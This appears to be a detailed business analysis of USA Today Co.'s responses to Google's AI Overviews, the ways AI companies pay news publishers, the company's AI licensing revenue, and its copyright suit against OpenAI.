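Some simple arithmetic shows how large the other changes would have to be. Let *s* be the share of a publisher's search clicks that would normally come from searches that now show an AI Overview. If the 39.8% loss applies to those searches, and all other influences together raise search traffic by a proportion *g*, a net gain of 5% requires:

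(1 + g) × (1 − 0.398s) = 1.05

| Share of clicks exposed to AI Overviews | Clicks lost to AI Overviews | Other growth needed for a 5% net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 12% | 19% |
| 60% | 24% | 38% |

The first row is quite plausible for a large news publisher, because Google shows fewer overviews for trending searches than for questions. The last row would require an exceptional run of news or a big gain in ranking. A site full of recipes or medical advice might be closer to that row, without such growth to offset the loss.

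The gains among the 44 publishers went mainly to institutional brands, which the total doesn't show. Small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, according to figures from the audience measurement company Chartbeat, cited by PPC Land. USA Today Co. may be seeing both trends, with gains at its national title and losses at its local papers.

None of the three studies measured what happens when one publisher opts out. The randomized study compared searching with and without AI Overviews. When a publisher uses Google's setting to opt out, everyone still gets AI Overviews, so that publisher should not expect to recover the lost 39.8%.

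### Reed's timetable and the World Cup

Reed told The Wall Street Journal in late July that it was time to take a stand against Google. When an analyst asked on the August earnings call whether he would consider blocking its crawlers, Reed said yes. He thought the day was getting closer and said "definitely there's a line of sight there." He suggested it might be nine, 12 or 15 months away, which would be between May and November 2027, but he did not commit to a date.

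He said he would prefer a "fair licensing deal" under which the company's articles appeared in both ordinary results and AI summaries. He said the company would block Google first if it had to do so to get one. He also argued that a block would cost little, because search brings in a small amount of revenue and many visitors from it leave after one page.

The company's World Cup coverage, however, drew nearly 65% of its 97 million page views, or about 63 million, from search. USA Today Co. had organised much of the work around Google. Digiday reported that the sports desk prepared five "shell files" a day, article drafts that AI tools helped fill with background, photographs and links from earlier stories. When news broke, an editor could add two sentences and a headline and publish at once, before Google had produced an AI Overview.

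Alicia DelGallo, the editorial director of USA Today Sports, expected more traffic than earlier World Cups had brought, but much less than the same tournament would have brought a year or so before. So search could still bring in an enormous audience for the right event, even if AI Overviews had already reduced it. If the company had blocked Googlebot, the shell files would have served little purpose.

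Reed could still be right about the money. If each thousand page views earned $10 to $20 in advertising, an illustrative guess, the World Cup visits from search were worth $0.6 million to $1.3 million. That is less than 2% of the company's digital advertising revenue in the second quarter. But a block would affect coverage of every subject, not just the tournament.

USA Today Co. has not published the share of its revenue that depends on Google. Its digital advertising was running at about $320 million a year in mid-2026. If Google search accounted for 10% of that, blocking Google's crawler would cost $32 million a year, and at 25% it would cost $80 million. Neither figure includes new subscribers who first arrive through search. The threat would pay off only if a licence brought in more than the lost revenue or the block were short.

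The new setting has weakened the case for a complete block since Reed spoke. The company can now keep its articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and disallow Google-Extended to refuse training, without giving up visits like those from the World Cup. This partial block would be a more credible first step in a negotiation because the company could keep it up for longer. But it would put less pressure on Google, whose ordinary results would still include USA Today.

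### Google's deals with publishers

Google has begun signing AI agreements with news companies. In June, Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that the company was exploring new kinds of AI partnership. In mid-October, Tobitt's (2026) *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* listed CNN and the British newspaper group Reach as Google's newest partners. The Brazilian newspaper Folha had also announced a deal.

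According to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, publishers that sign the new Google deals cannot opt out of AI indexing. By signing, USA Today Co. would give up its main bargaining tool for the length of the contract. It would therefore need either a fee that allowed for further falls in search traffic or a right to leave if traffic fell by more than an agreed amount.

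USA Today Co. does not appear to have signed with Google or blocked it by early December 2026. Other large publishers have also been cautious. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., said in August that what his company gets from Google was still worth having despite falling search traffic (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*).

Reformatting would probably do little to win a Google deal. Search does not use Markdown, and Googlebot already collects the company's pages in a form Google can read. Google may lack a direct feed, and it would lack permission if publishers chose to withhold it.

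### The advertising-technology suit

USA Today Co. is also suing Google over advertising technology, not AI or copyright. In June 2023, when it was still called Gannett, it accused Google in a federal court in New York of monopolising the tools that publishers and advertisers use to trade online ad space. The court has refused Google's request to decide the case without a trial, which is set for 5 April 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

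The company estimates its losses up to 2024 at $901 million, slightly more than its market value in early November. If it won that amount and the court tripled it, as American competition law allows, the award would be about $2.7 billion. A win would not settle whether Google may use the company's articles in AI answers. But the trial begins a month before the earliest date in Reed's range, and a large award would, after any appeals, make it easier for the company to do without Google's traffic.

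## How AI companies pay publishers

AI companies pay for news in several ways, most of them based on how many pages are fetched, how many answers are given or how much money is earned. Making pages easier for machines to read can directly raise a publisher's income only if the payment depends on how machines use those pages. Under other contracts, reformatting can help only by making a buyer more willing to sign, renew or pay more.

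### Fixed fees

With a fixed fee, the AI company pays an agreed sum for stated rights over a set period, regardless of how often it uses an article. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. It is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), which summarises a guide from the advertising software organisation Prebid. eWeek's *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies* describes OpenAI as paying publishers for unlimited access instead of for each use.

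With a fixed fee, the AI company risks paying for articles it hardly uses, and the publisher won't earn more if use grows.

Amazon's agreement with The New York Times, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts of them in real time in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). A contract has to name such uses separately because, Brinsa warns, permission to train does not imply permission to retrieve, and permission to cite an article does not cover reproducing long passages from it.

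A publisher with a fixed-fee contract earns nothing extra from better formatting during the contract. Better formatting might help at renewal if the AI company has started using the articles more.

### Payment per crawl

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl charges an AI company each time its crawler fetches a page. The publisher sets a price of at least $0.001 and can charge more for some pages than for others. Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner at the end of each day. It then keeps an undisclosed share and pays the publisher the rest. Amazon Web Services offers a similar system in which crawlers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value.

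The publisher can check this count against its own server logs, because every charge matches a request recorded there. But if a crawler keeps a copy of the page, the AI company pays only once, no matter how many answers it later builds from that copy. At the minimum price, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's share, so a publisher would need 50 billion fetches a year to match News Corp's $50 million. It can ask for a higher price, but it still needs a buyer, and Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays.

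Converting pages to Markdown may make them cheaper to serve, but it does not change how many fetches the publisher can bill for. That number could fall if crawlers knew which pages had changed. Conroy's Cloudflare blog post, *Making AI search smarter*, estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed. Cloudflare is studying signals that would let crawlers skip those pages. If half of a publisher's paid fetches were to unchanged pages, a signal that let crawlers skip all of them would halve its income from paid fetches.

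### Payment per retrieval or citation

In July 2026, Cloudflare began moving from Pay Per Crawl towards Pay Per Use. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch one page once and cite it in thousands of answers, and fetch another repeatedly without using it. Cloudflare's first partners are two search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, while You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Cloudflare describes both arrangements as experiments.

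Ceramic pays publishers when their pages appear in search results, although people often describe this change as a move to paying per answer. A page can appear in the results without contributing to the answer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by the marketing company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. At the same price per unit, a publisher paid for every retrieval would earn more than six times as much as one paid only when its page reached an answer.

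Paying only for citations would also leave publishers unpaid when an AI system uses a page without citing it. Pachal points to an Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts, in which ChatGPT often used Reddit to understand a subject but rarely credited it. Similarly, a local paper's background article on the Mill Street bridge could help a model interpret the council's vote without being cited, and the paper would earn nothing.

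The AI company normally does the counting, because only it can see which passages its model received. Google also judges how much each publisher contributed. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported in September that Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays when a publisher's content contributes "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Participants see a monthly payment in Search Console but not how Google calculated it, and they can leave at any time. Google had approached dozens of publishers, possibly more, and the pilot appealed more to small and mid-sized ones than to large ones.

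Under its arrangement with Cloudflare, Ceramic will tell publishers which main queries their content appeared for, which page and snippet it showed, and their average position in the results. USA Today Co. could use this data to test its new formats even if the payments were small.

Machine-readable content matters most under this method. If an extractor drops the table of repair costs, the bridge story may lose a paid citation. But the publisher takes nearly all the risk, because it pays for the reporting and reformatting in advance and earns nothing if the engine cites another source. The income is also hard to forecast. In Digiday's *Media Briefing* on publishers' first-quarter results, Daniel Kurnos of the investment bank Benchmark said it was "just too early to know" whether licensing would work out as USA Today Co. and IAC, the parent of People Inc., expected.

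### A share of revenue

An AI company can instead share part of its revenue with publishers. eWeek reports that Perplexity does this when it cites or accesses a publisher's content, and pays no upfront fee. This limits Perplexity's costs if few people use its product, but publishers share the commercial risk of a business they do not control.

ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' websites, promises publishers half of the advertising revenue from its answers. Its software estimates how much of an answer came from each source and splits the money accordingly. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that ProRata had agreements covering almost 1,500 publications and had installed its search box on more than 150 of them. But Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of AI licensing deals, said in September that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its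 publishers.

What is counted can matter more than the price. In this example, an answer engine fetches the bridge story four times in a month, retrieves it for 1,000 questions and cites it in 150 answers. The table uses a price of $0.001 for each fetch, retrieval or citation. The revenue share is based on each answer earning two cents in advertising, the engine giving half of that to publishers, and the bridge story supplying a fifth of each answer that cites it. The $0.001 is Cloudflare's minimum price per fetch, and the other figures are invented.

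| Payment method | What the parties count | Count for the bridge story | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Nothing | None | Nothing beyond the fee |
| Per crawl | Fetches of the page | 4 | $0.004 |
| Per retrieval | Appearances in the engine's search results | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| Per citation | Answers that cite the story | 150 | $0.15 |
| Share of revenue | The story's part of the advertising revenue | One fifth of half of $3 | $0.30 |

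A publisher could raise its price per fetch to make up the difference, but it would have to guess how often the AI company would reuse each copy.

### Sale through a marketplace

With a marketplace, publishers and AI companies don't have to negotiate every contract separately, but they still need one of the payment methods above. One marketplace, TollBit, lets a site set the price bots pay for access. Pachal reports that more than 7,000 publisher sites have TollBit's technology.

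Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace, which it designed with USA Today Co., The Associated Press, Condé Nast and other American publishers, in February 2026. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that publishers set the licensing and usage terms, and AI developers choose content to base particular kinds of answers on. Publishers receive payment for "delivered value" and reports on how buyers used their work. Microsoft first used the marketplace for answers in its Copilot assistant and was adding Yahoo as an outside buyer.

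Microsoft has not publicly explained how it calculates delivered value. It runs the marketplace and also buys content there for its own Copilot, so publishers depend on it both as a customer and as the record keeper. Publishers can refuse a low offer because they set their own terms, but no buyer has to make a higher one.

Other marketplaces serve companies that want licensed news for their own staff. Dow Jones's Factiva, a business information service, pays royalties when corporate AI systems retrieve publishers' articles. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* presents these royalties as a way for smaller publishers to earn money from AI without an OpenAI contract. Cloudflare vice-president Lara Cohen told Pachal that the company is working on a system that would alert publishers when a buyer wanted their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate.

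A standard format could be more useful in a marketplace than in a single large contract, because a buyer that takes articles from hundreds of publishers does not want hundreds of layouts. The marketplace operator would probably choose a common format that sellers would have to follow. In that case, USA Today Co. would benefit more from accurate, well-labelled fields in its publishing system than from a finished set of Markdown pages.

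### Standards for stating licence terms

robots.txt lets a publisher admit or refuse a bot but gives it no way to name a price. *Really Simple Licensing* (RSL) adds a machine-readable licence to the file. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a site can offer its content free, in return for credit, by subscription, or for a payment per crawl or per inference. Inference is the stage at which a model produces an answer, so payment per inference is a form of payment per use.

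The terms can also depend on the purpose, the type of user and the country. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, RSL Collective's evidence to a House of Lords committee, lists training, AI summaries and ordinary web search as separate purposes. A local paper could therefore let search engines index a story, let schools use it for free and ask a commercial answer engine to pay.

IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for digital advertising, released version 1.0 of its *Content Monetization Protocols* (CoMP) for public comment in March (IAB Tech Lab, 2026). CoMP lets publishers and marketplaces tell an AI system what they are offering, so that both sides can agree on commercial terms before crawling starts. MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes Machine-Readable Tag Allowing LLMs To Crawl Content* (2026) notes that publishers can fit CoMP to their existing commercial strategy. Publishers use RSL to make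 an offer to every bot, whereas CoMP focuses on the exchange between buyer and seller. RSL co-founder Doug Leeds has said that the two groups are working on ways to combine RSL and CoMP.

AI companies have been slow to honour either standard. When USA Today Co. joined RSL in late 2025, Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content* reported that AI companies were not yet complying with it and that RSL could not force them to. Digiday's *The coalition of the willing (and unable)* reported that Google and Meta attended an IAB Tech Lab meeting on payment standards but the other major AI platforms did not. The clearest progress since then has been on the publishers' side, where the network companies Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have agreed to use RSL to validate crawlers, according to Veseling's *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (2026).

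Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to support the same signal as Google for refusing AI training. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the proposal to Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Publishers can use the signal to refuse training, but not to set a price for it. The four companies have different timetables, and compliance is voluntary, as *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out. None of the four appears to have promised to honour RSL's payment terms.

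### The market in late 2026

Rob Kelly, who hosts the programme Media & the Machine and once ran licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, has logged 99 AI content deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his finding that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals, and retrieval is catching up.

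Those two measurements are not quite the same, since a contract can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Kelly also counts deals, not dollars, so an agreement the size of News Corp's counts as much as a small one. A decline is still plausible, because the legal position gives AI companies a reason to delay buying training rights. Pachal notes that the US Department of Justice has supported the view that training is fair use, which would make it lawful without a licence. The department was less certain about AI output that reconstructs and distributes an original work.

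AI companies are still interested in training data, and they evidently want a great deal of text that they do not expect to pay for. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that in June 2026, training accounted for 52% of crawler requests with an identified purpose, up from 22% in spring 2025.

Large deals appear to be slowing. Pachal cites a publishing executive who said at a Digiday event in London that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. He also cites the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya, who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. These are two people's impressions, but Reed has also told investors that deals have slowed. According to Tobitt, OpenAI has about 20 publisher agreements and faces a similar number of active lawsuits.

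Some newer deals provide customers as well as money. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a sales lead. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on terms that let it sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers. A newspaper group with more than a million digital subscribers might value such a button more than a small payment per citation.

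Buyers largely set the prices. Google decides what a contribution is worth, Perplexity offers a share of revenue instead of a fee, and publishers that post their own prices often wait for someone to accept them. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that publishers have more power than they use, because AI systems become less useful without a supply of good new writing. That is true of publishers as a group, but much less true of a single newspaper company. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers have the weakest position, since large ones can afford lawyers and small ones mainly want people to discover them.

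### SPUR and the RSL Collective

Publishers have begun to act together to get better terms. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. In October it gained more than 40 members, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist. SPUR develops technical standards and a licensing framework, but it does not sell licences, and its members make their own deals.

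SPUR's telemetry standard addresses the problem of who does the counting by giving AI companies a common way to report how they use news. Publisher groups backed the standard in an appeal to the EU and Canada in October (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). Common reports would let a publisher compare buyers and question a payment that looked too low. AI companies would still have to agree to produce the reports, and publishers couldn't fully trust the figures until an outside auditor had checked the companies' records.

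The RSL Collective sells AI companies a *blanket licence*, one contract covering all participating publishers' content, as music rights societies do for songs. It renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026 and signed Yahoo as its first licensee. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a fee linked to revenue for using members' content in its AI search engine, Scout, and that the collective divides the money according to use. Leeds would not disclose the amount.

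Membership in the collective is free and non-exclusive. John Boyden, its head of partnerships, said in April that a publisher could join one month and leave the next, and should make its own deal if it could get a better one. He described compensation for the vast majority of publishers as "effectively zero", so most of them risk little by joining. But these terms also limit the collective's power, because it cannot threaten to withhold articles that its members are free to sell elsewhere. An AI company can sign the few members it needs most and ignore the rest.

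In Denmark, almost the whole news industry negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO, which has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in their results. The Reuters Institute reported that DPCMO had not signed with most major generative AI companies, and in February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. Negotiating together has evidently not been enough to secure those deals, but Denmark is a small market, and an AI company could manage without Danish news more easily than without most American news.

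The consultancy Mather Economics estimated in November that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and on a model of how training data improves AI systems. Such a model can indicate how much content contributes to those systems, but not how much a company will agree to pay while it can still get much of the content free.

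### Whether format influences buyers

AI companies have said more about the content they want than about how they want it delivered. Microsoft reports that, in its own tests, premium content meaningfully improved Copilot's answers. It stresses trustworthy sources and says much authoritative material is in archives or behind paywalls. Amazon bought the right to show Times material in real time, which makes freshness part of the deal. You.com's scheme covers premium content that an agent needs at a given moment.

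It is mostly publishers and consultants who argue for the value of local coverage and exclusivity. Sellers are also the main advocates of clear rights. Boyden described fragmented ownership and the lack of a pricing model as AI companies' biggest problems, and offered them the mostly legal convenience of signing one contract instead of 100,000.

Reed claims that machine-readable content will help sell licences, but no AI company appears to have said publicly that format decided a deal. Microsoft's announcement of its marketplace does not mention page formats. This is weak evidence against the reformatting plan, since buyers rarely explain their choices and engineers may discuss delivery only after the lawyers have agreed on terms.

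The case for reformatting is that clean text lowers a licensee's processing and token costs. A licensee that has paid for access may also use the articles more if its engineers can add them to a product in a day instead of a month.

However, a capable buyer can convert pages itself or hire someone to do it cheaply. The data broker Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, according to Pachal. If USA Today Co.'s titles published 2,000 stories a day (a hypothetical figure), Exa would charge $730 for a year's output of 730,000 stories, or $7,300 to fetch each story ten times. That price covers crawling as well as conversion, so the conversion alone is presumably worth less.

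Savings on tokens could be larger, but they would still be small compared with a major licence fee. Suppose clean Markdown removes 500 tokens of clutter from each story that the buyer's own extractor would have left in, and the buyer's model costs $1 per million input tokens. If the model processed the company's stories 100 million times in a year, the buyer would save $50,000. News Corp's agreement brings in about a thousand times that amount each year.

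USA Today Co. could supply information that a Markdown copy of a public web page lacks and that a buyer can't easily reconstruct: immediate notices of corrections and deletions, the full text of subscriber-only articles, and labels showing which photographs and agency stories the company has no right to resell. This would reduce processing costs and the risk of errors and legal disputes.

USA Today Co. could test whether AI companies value the format by quoting two prices in its next negotiations, a lower one for access to ordinary web pages and a higher one for a labelled feed with corrections and rights information. If every buyer chose the web pages, the format would have little value to them. If some paid more for the feed, the company could use the price difference to work out how much it could afford to spend on producing the feed.

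## USA Today Co.'s AI licences and its suit against OpenAI

USA Today Co. licenses its journalism to three AI companies and has not published what any of them pays. It is suing a fourth, OpenAI, for more than $250 million over articles that it says OpenAI took without permission. The licences support the lawsuit as evidence that the articles have a market price, and the lawsuit gives other AI companies a reason to pay for licences.

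### The known licences

Digiday's *USA Today Co.'s AI licensing deals drive 'notable' revenue in Q1* named Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta as the three licensees in spring 2026. Amazon, which licenses articles from The New York Times, was not among them.

USA Today Co.'s agreement with Perplexity dates from 2025, when the company was still called Gannett. Perplexity first shared revenue with publishers, and Columbia Journalism Review lists the Gannett licence among Perplexity's later experiments with other kinds of deal. In October 2025 Perplexity set up a $42.5 million pool for publishers under its Comet Plus subscription. It is unclear whether USA Today Co. gets any of that money.

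On 30 October 2025, alongside its third-quarter results, Gannett (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to join its Publisher Content Marketplace. The announcement gave no price, duration or list of titles.

The Meta agreement followed in December 2025. According to USA TODAY Co., it lasts several years and covers new and archived articles from USA Today, more than 200 local titles and the group's sports wires. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, uses the articles to answer questions about the news and links to them. The company did not mention Newsquest's British titles in its announcement and kept the terms confidential.

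It also did not say whether Meta may train models on the archive. Old articles would be useful for training, but an assistant can also retrieve them to explain the background to a current story. Reed evidently sees the archive as something to sell. He told investors in April that the company was digitising more of it, including material that "hasn't been available for training". But he expected real-time articles to become more valuable than the archive.

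### Digital other revenue by quarter

The company reports the licence fees under *digital other revenue*, which also includes syndication, affiliate income (commission on sales that begin with a link in an article) and other content partnerships. It does not publish what share of this revenue comes from AI.

The table combines figures from Digiday, PPC Land and Griffin. The last column is a calculation.

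| Quarter of 2026 | Digital other revenue | Change from a year earlier | Total revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $33.75 million | +125.6% | $548.5 million | 6.2% |
| Second | $20.4 million | +20.2% | $536.3 million | 3.8% |
| Third | $21.3 million | +24.8% | $519.2 million | 4.1% |

The growth rates give a rough idea of how much of this comes from AI. They imply that the line brought in about $15 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $17 million in each of the next two. If syndication and affiliate income had stayed level and the company had earned nothing from AI a year earlier, the year-over-year increases would equal its AI income: $18.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, $3.4 million in the second and $4.2 million in the third.

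Either assumption could be wrong. The increases understate AI income if the Perplexity licence already contributed in 2025, and overstate it if affiliate sales or syndication grew. Still, AI licences seem the only plausible reason for the line to more than double in one quarter and then fall by $13 million in the next.

Reed called the income "a little bit lumpy or unpredictable" in the short term, and chief financial officer Trisha Gosser warned in April that the first quarter had been unusually strong. The company has only three known AI customers, so one contract can change the total substantially. Accounting rules may exaggerate the swings. An American company generally books the fee for an existing archive when the buyer gets access to it, even if the buyer pays in instalments. It spreads the fee for a continuing supply of new articles over the life of the contract. A licence that covers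 both, as Meta's does, could produce one very large quarter followed by several smaller ones. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because USA Today Co. has not said how it books the Meta fee.

The first-quarter cash figures are reasonably consistent with this. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off costs, rose by $22.6 million from a year earlier, but free cash flow fell by $3.8 million. Higher interest payments and reorganisation costs account for about $10 million of the gap. Some of the other $16 million may be licence fees that the company had booked but not yet collected, though ordinary changes in the timing of bills could have the same effect.

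Licence fees matter more to profit than their share of revenue suggests, because reselling an existing article costs little. In February, USA TODAY Co. (2026) told investors that it expected the AI deals it had signed in 2025 to be "highly accretive" to adjusted EBITDA. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, digital other revenue fell by $13.4 million and adjusted EBITDA fell by $16.2 million. Other parts of the business also changed, but the drop in digital other revenue, though a small line, could account for most of the drop in adjusted EBITDA.

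### Whether AI earned more than advertising

USA Today Co. made less money from AI than from advertising in the first quarter, although PPC Land reported the reverse in its headline. Digital advertising alone brought in $80.9 million, and the company also sells print ads. All of its digital other revenue, of which AI was only a part, came to 42% of the digital advertising figure (PPC Land, 2026).

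AI licences probably contributed far more to the company's growth than digital advertising did, since digital other revenue grew by $18.8 million from a year earlier while digital advertising shrank by 3%, or about $2.5 million. But in the third quarter, digital other revenue rose by only $4.2 million, while digital advertising fell by 13.9% from $87.2 million, a loss of about $12 million. Even if all of that increase came from AI, it replaced only about a third of the lost advertising revenue.

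### Paid uses and the value of a visitor

The company's licences might eventually pay by use. To show what that would require, this example assumes that all of the second quarter's $20.4 million in digital other revenue came from payments for individual uses. Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001 per fetch is a posted price, but the two higher prices in the table are invented.

For comparison, the company earned $79.8 million from digital advertising in the same quarter, when it averaged 158 million visitors a month. That is about 17 cents per visitor per month.

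| Price per use | Uses needed to earn $20.4 million | Uses per day | Uses that equal one visitor's monthly advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | 20.4 billion | 224 million | 168 |
| $0.01 | 2.04 billion | 22.4 million | 17 |
| $0.10 | 204 million | 2.2 million | 2 |

At the lowest price, AI companies would have to pay for USA Today Co.'s articles 224 million times a day. The company's own answer engine, DeeperDive, handles about 390,000 interactions a day. Only a product with an enormous audience, such as Meta AI or ChatGPT, could generate 224 million uses a day, and it would have to draw on the articles very often. The company therefore has good reason to prefer contracts with a guaranteed fee.

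The average was 17 cents per monthly visitor, but the American sites earned about 21 cents and the British ones about 8 cents. At the same price per use, it would therefore take far fewer uses to replace the advertising revenue from a British visitor.

A month's advertising revenue from one visitor is also too high a price for one answer, since a visitor may read several articles in a month. In the first quarter the company's sites had 1.4 billion page views a month, so digital advertising earned about 1.9 cents per page view. An AI answer that replaced one page view would have to earn the publisher the same amount, 19 times Cloudflare's minimum, to make up for the lost advertising. This is a slight overestimate, because digital advertising includes classified notices and other sales that do not depend closely on page views. Many people who ask an AI product about the news would never have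 visited a newspaper's site, so even a tenth of a cent for answering them is a gain for the publisher.

### The third-quarter results

On 5 November 2026 the company reported that total revenue had fallen 7.4% from a year earlier to $519.2 million. On a same-store basis, which leaves out businesses it has bought or sold, revenue fell 5.8%. Adjusted EBITDA fell 36% to $36.6 million. The net loss narrowed from $39.2 million to $4.6 million, but 24/7 Wall St. attributes part of the result to asset sales, a tax benefit and other items outside normal operations.

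Reed blamed changes in search and rising costs, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026). The new cuts are meant to save $100 million a year, and the company completed a programme of the same size only a year earlier. If the new cuts succeed, they will save about $25 million a quarter, more than the $21.3 million that AI licensing, syndication and affiliate income together brought in.

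The company also now expects digital revenue to pass half of total revenue in 2027, a year later than it expected in February. Digital revenue's share rose to 48% in the third quarter, from 46.9% a year before, but only because print was shrinking faster. Digital revenue fell 5.1%, to $249.3 million, while print and commercial revenue fell about 9%, to $269.9 million.

With print revenue unchanged, the company would have needed another $20.6 million of digital revenue in the quarter for digital to reach half of total revenue, which would have meant nearly doubling its digital other revenue. If print and digital revenue both kept shrinking at their current rates, digital would not overtake print until 2028. If digital revenue stopped falling, it would overtake print around the middle of 2027. One or two good AI licences could be enough to stop that fall. A large fee booked in a single quarter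 could also push digital's share past half for that quarter alone, so investors would learn more from the full-year share.

### The suit against OpenAI

On 8 October 2026 USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated publishers sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Goodman and Sonka (2026) reported in *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* that the case concerns 19 newspapers, including Louisville's Courier Journal. The publishers want a jury trial. They are seeking more than $250 million and the destruction of every GPT model that OpenAI trained on their articles, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026).

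PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026) summarises the 79-page complaint. The publishers make three kinds of legal claim:

- **Copyright infringement.** They allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of their articles to train its models, and that its products reproduce some of them.
- **Vicarious infringement.** This doctrine makes a company liable for infringement by others if it could have controlled them and profited from what they did.
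- **Removal of copyright information.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids anyone to strip out details such as an author's name or a copyright notice intentionally, knowing that this will help conceal infringement.

The publishers count 83,266 entries from usatoday.com in WebText, the collection of web pages that OpenAI assembled for its early model GPT-2. They allege that OpenAI then trained GPT-3 and later models on their articles, using WebText's successor, WebText2, and the public web archive Common Crawl.

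Other evidence concerns retrieval. An exhibit contains answers from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. The publishers say the model fetched and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press, The Tennessean and other titles. They also accuse OpenAI of training its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them. This part of the case is closer to USA Today Co.'s current business, because Microsoft and Meta pay the company to use its fresh articles in answering questions.

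The publishers did not sue Microsoft, though The New York Times and several other newspapers have sued both Microsoft and OpenAI. The publishers may have wanted to keep Microsoft as a paying customer.

News Corp's licence with OpenAI is also reportedly worth roughly $250 million over five years. The basis for USA Today Co.'s figure is unclear, but American law offers one way to calculate it. A publisher can usually claim at least $750 per infringed work without proving any loss, if the work was registered with the Copyright Office in time. At that minimum, damages for about 333,000 articles would total $250 million. The total would be far smaller if a court counted each issue of a newspaper as one work, and publishers in the related cases have asked for a ruling that each article counts separately.

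### OpenAI's defence and the related cases

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint by mid-October, according to PayAuthors. Its arguments in similar cases are the best guide to its likely defence. The same court has consolidated a group of these cases under Judge Sidney Stein, including those brought by The New York Times, the owners of the New York Daily News and Chicago Tribune, and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Copyhype (2026) reported in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The number of publishers' cases had passed a dozen by September, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

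On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on some or all of the claims without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that nobody owns facts and that its models learn facts and patterns of language from the articles instead of storing them for readers. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' text word for word, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

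That is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites old articles, but most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with news. The rate among people who asked about a particular article would be more useful to the court in judging whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper. OpenAI's expert did test prompts about 710 articles, and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. USA Today Co.'s exhibit may be harder to rebut with such figures, since it shows a recent model allegedly copying articles it had just retrieved.

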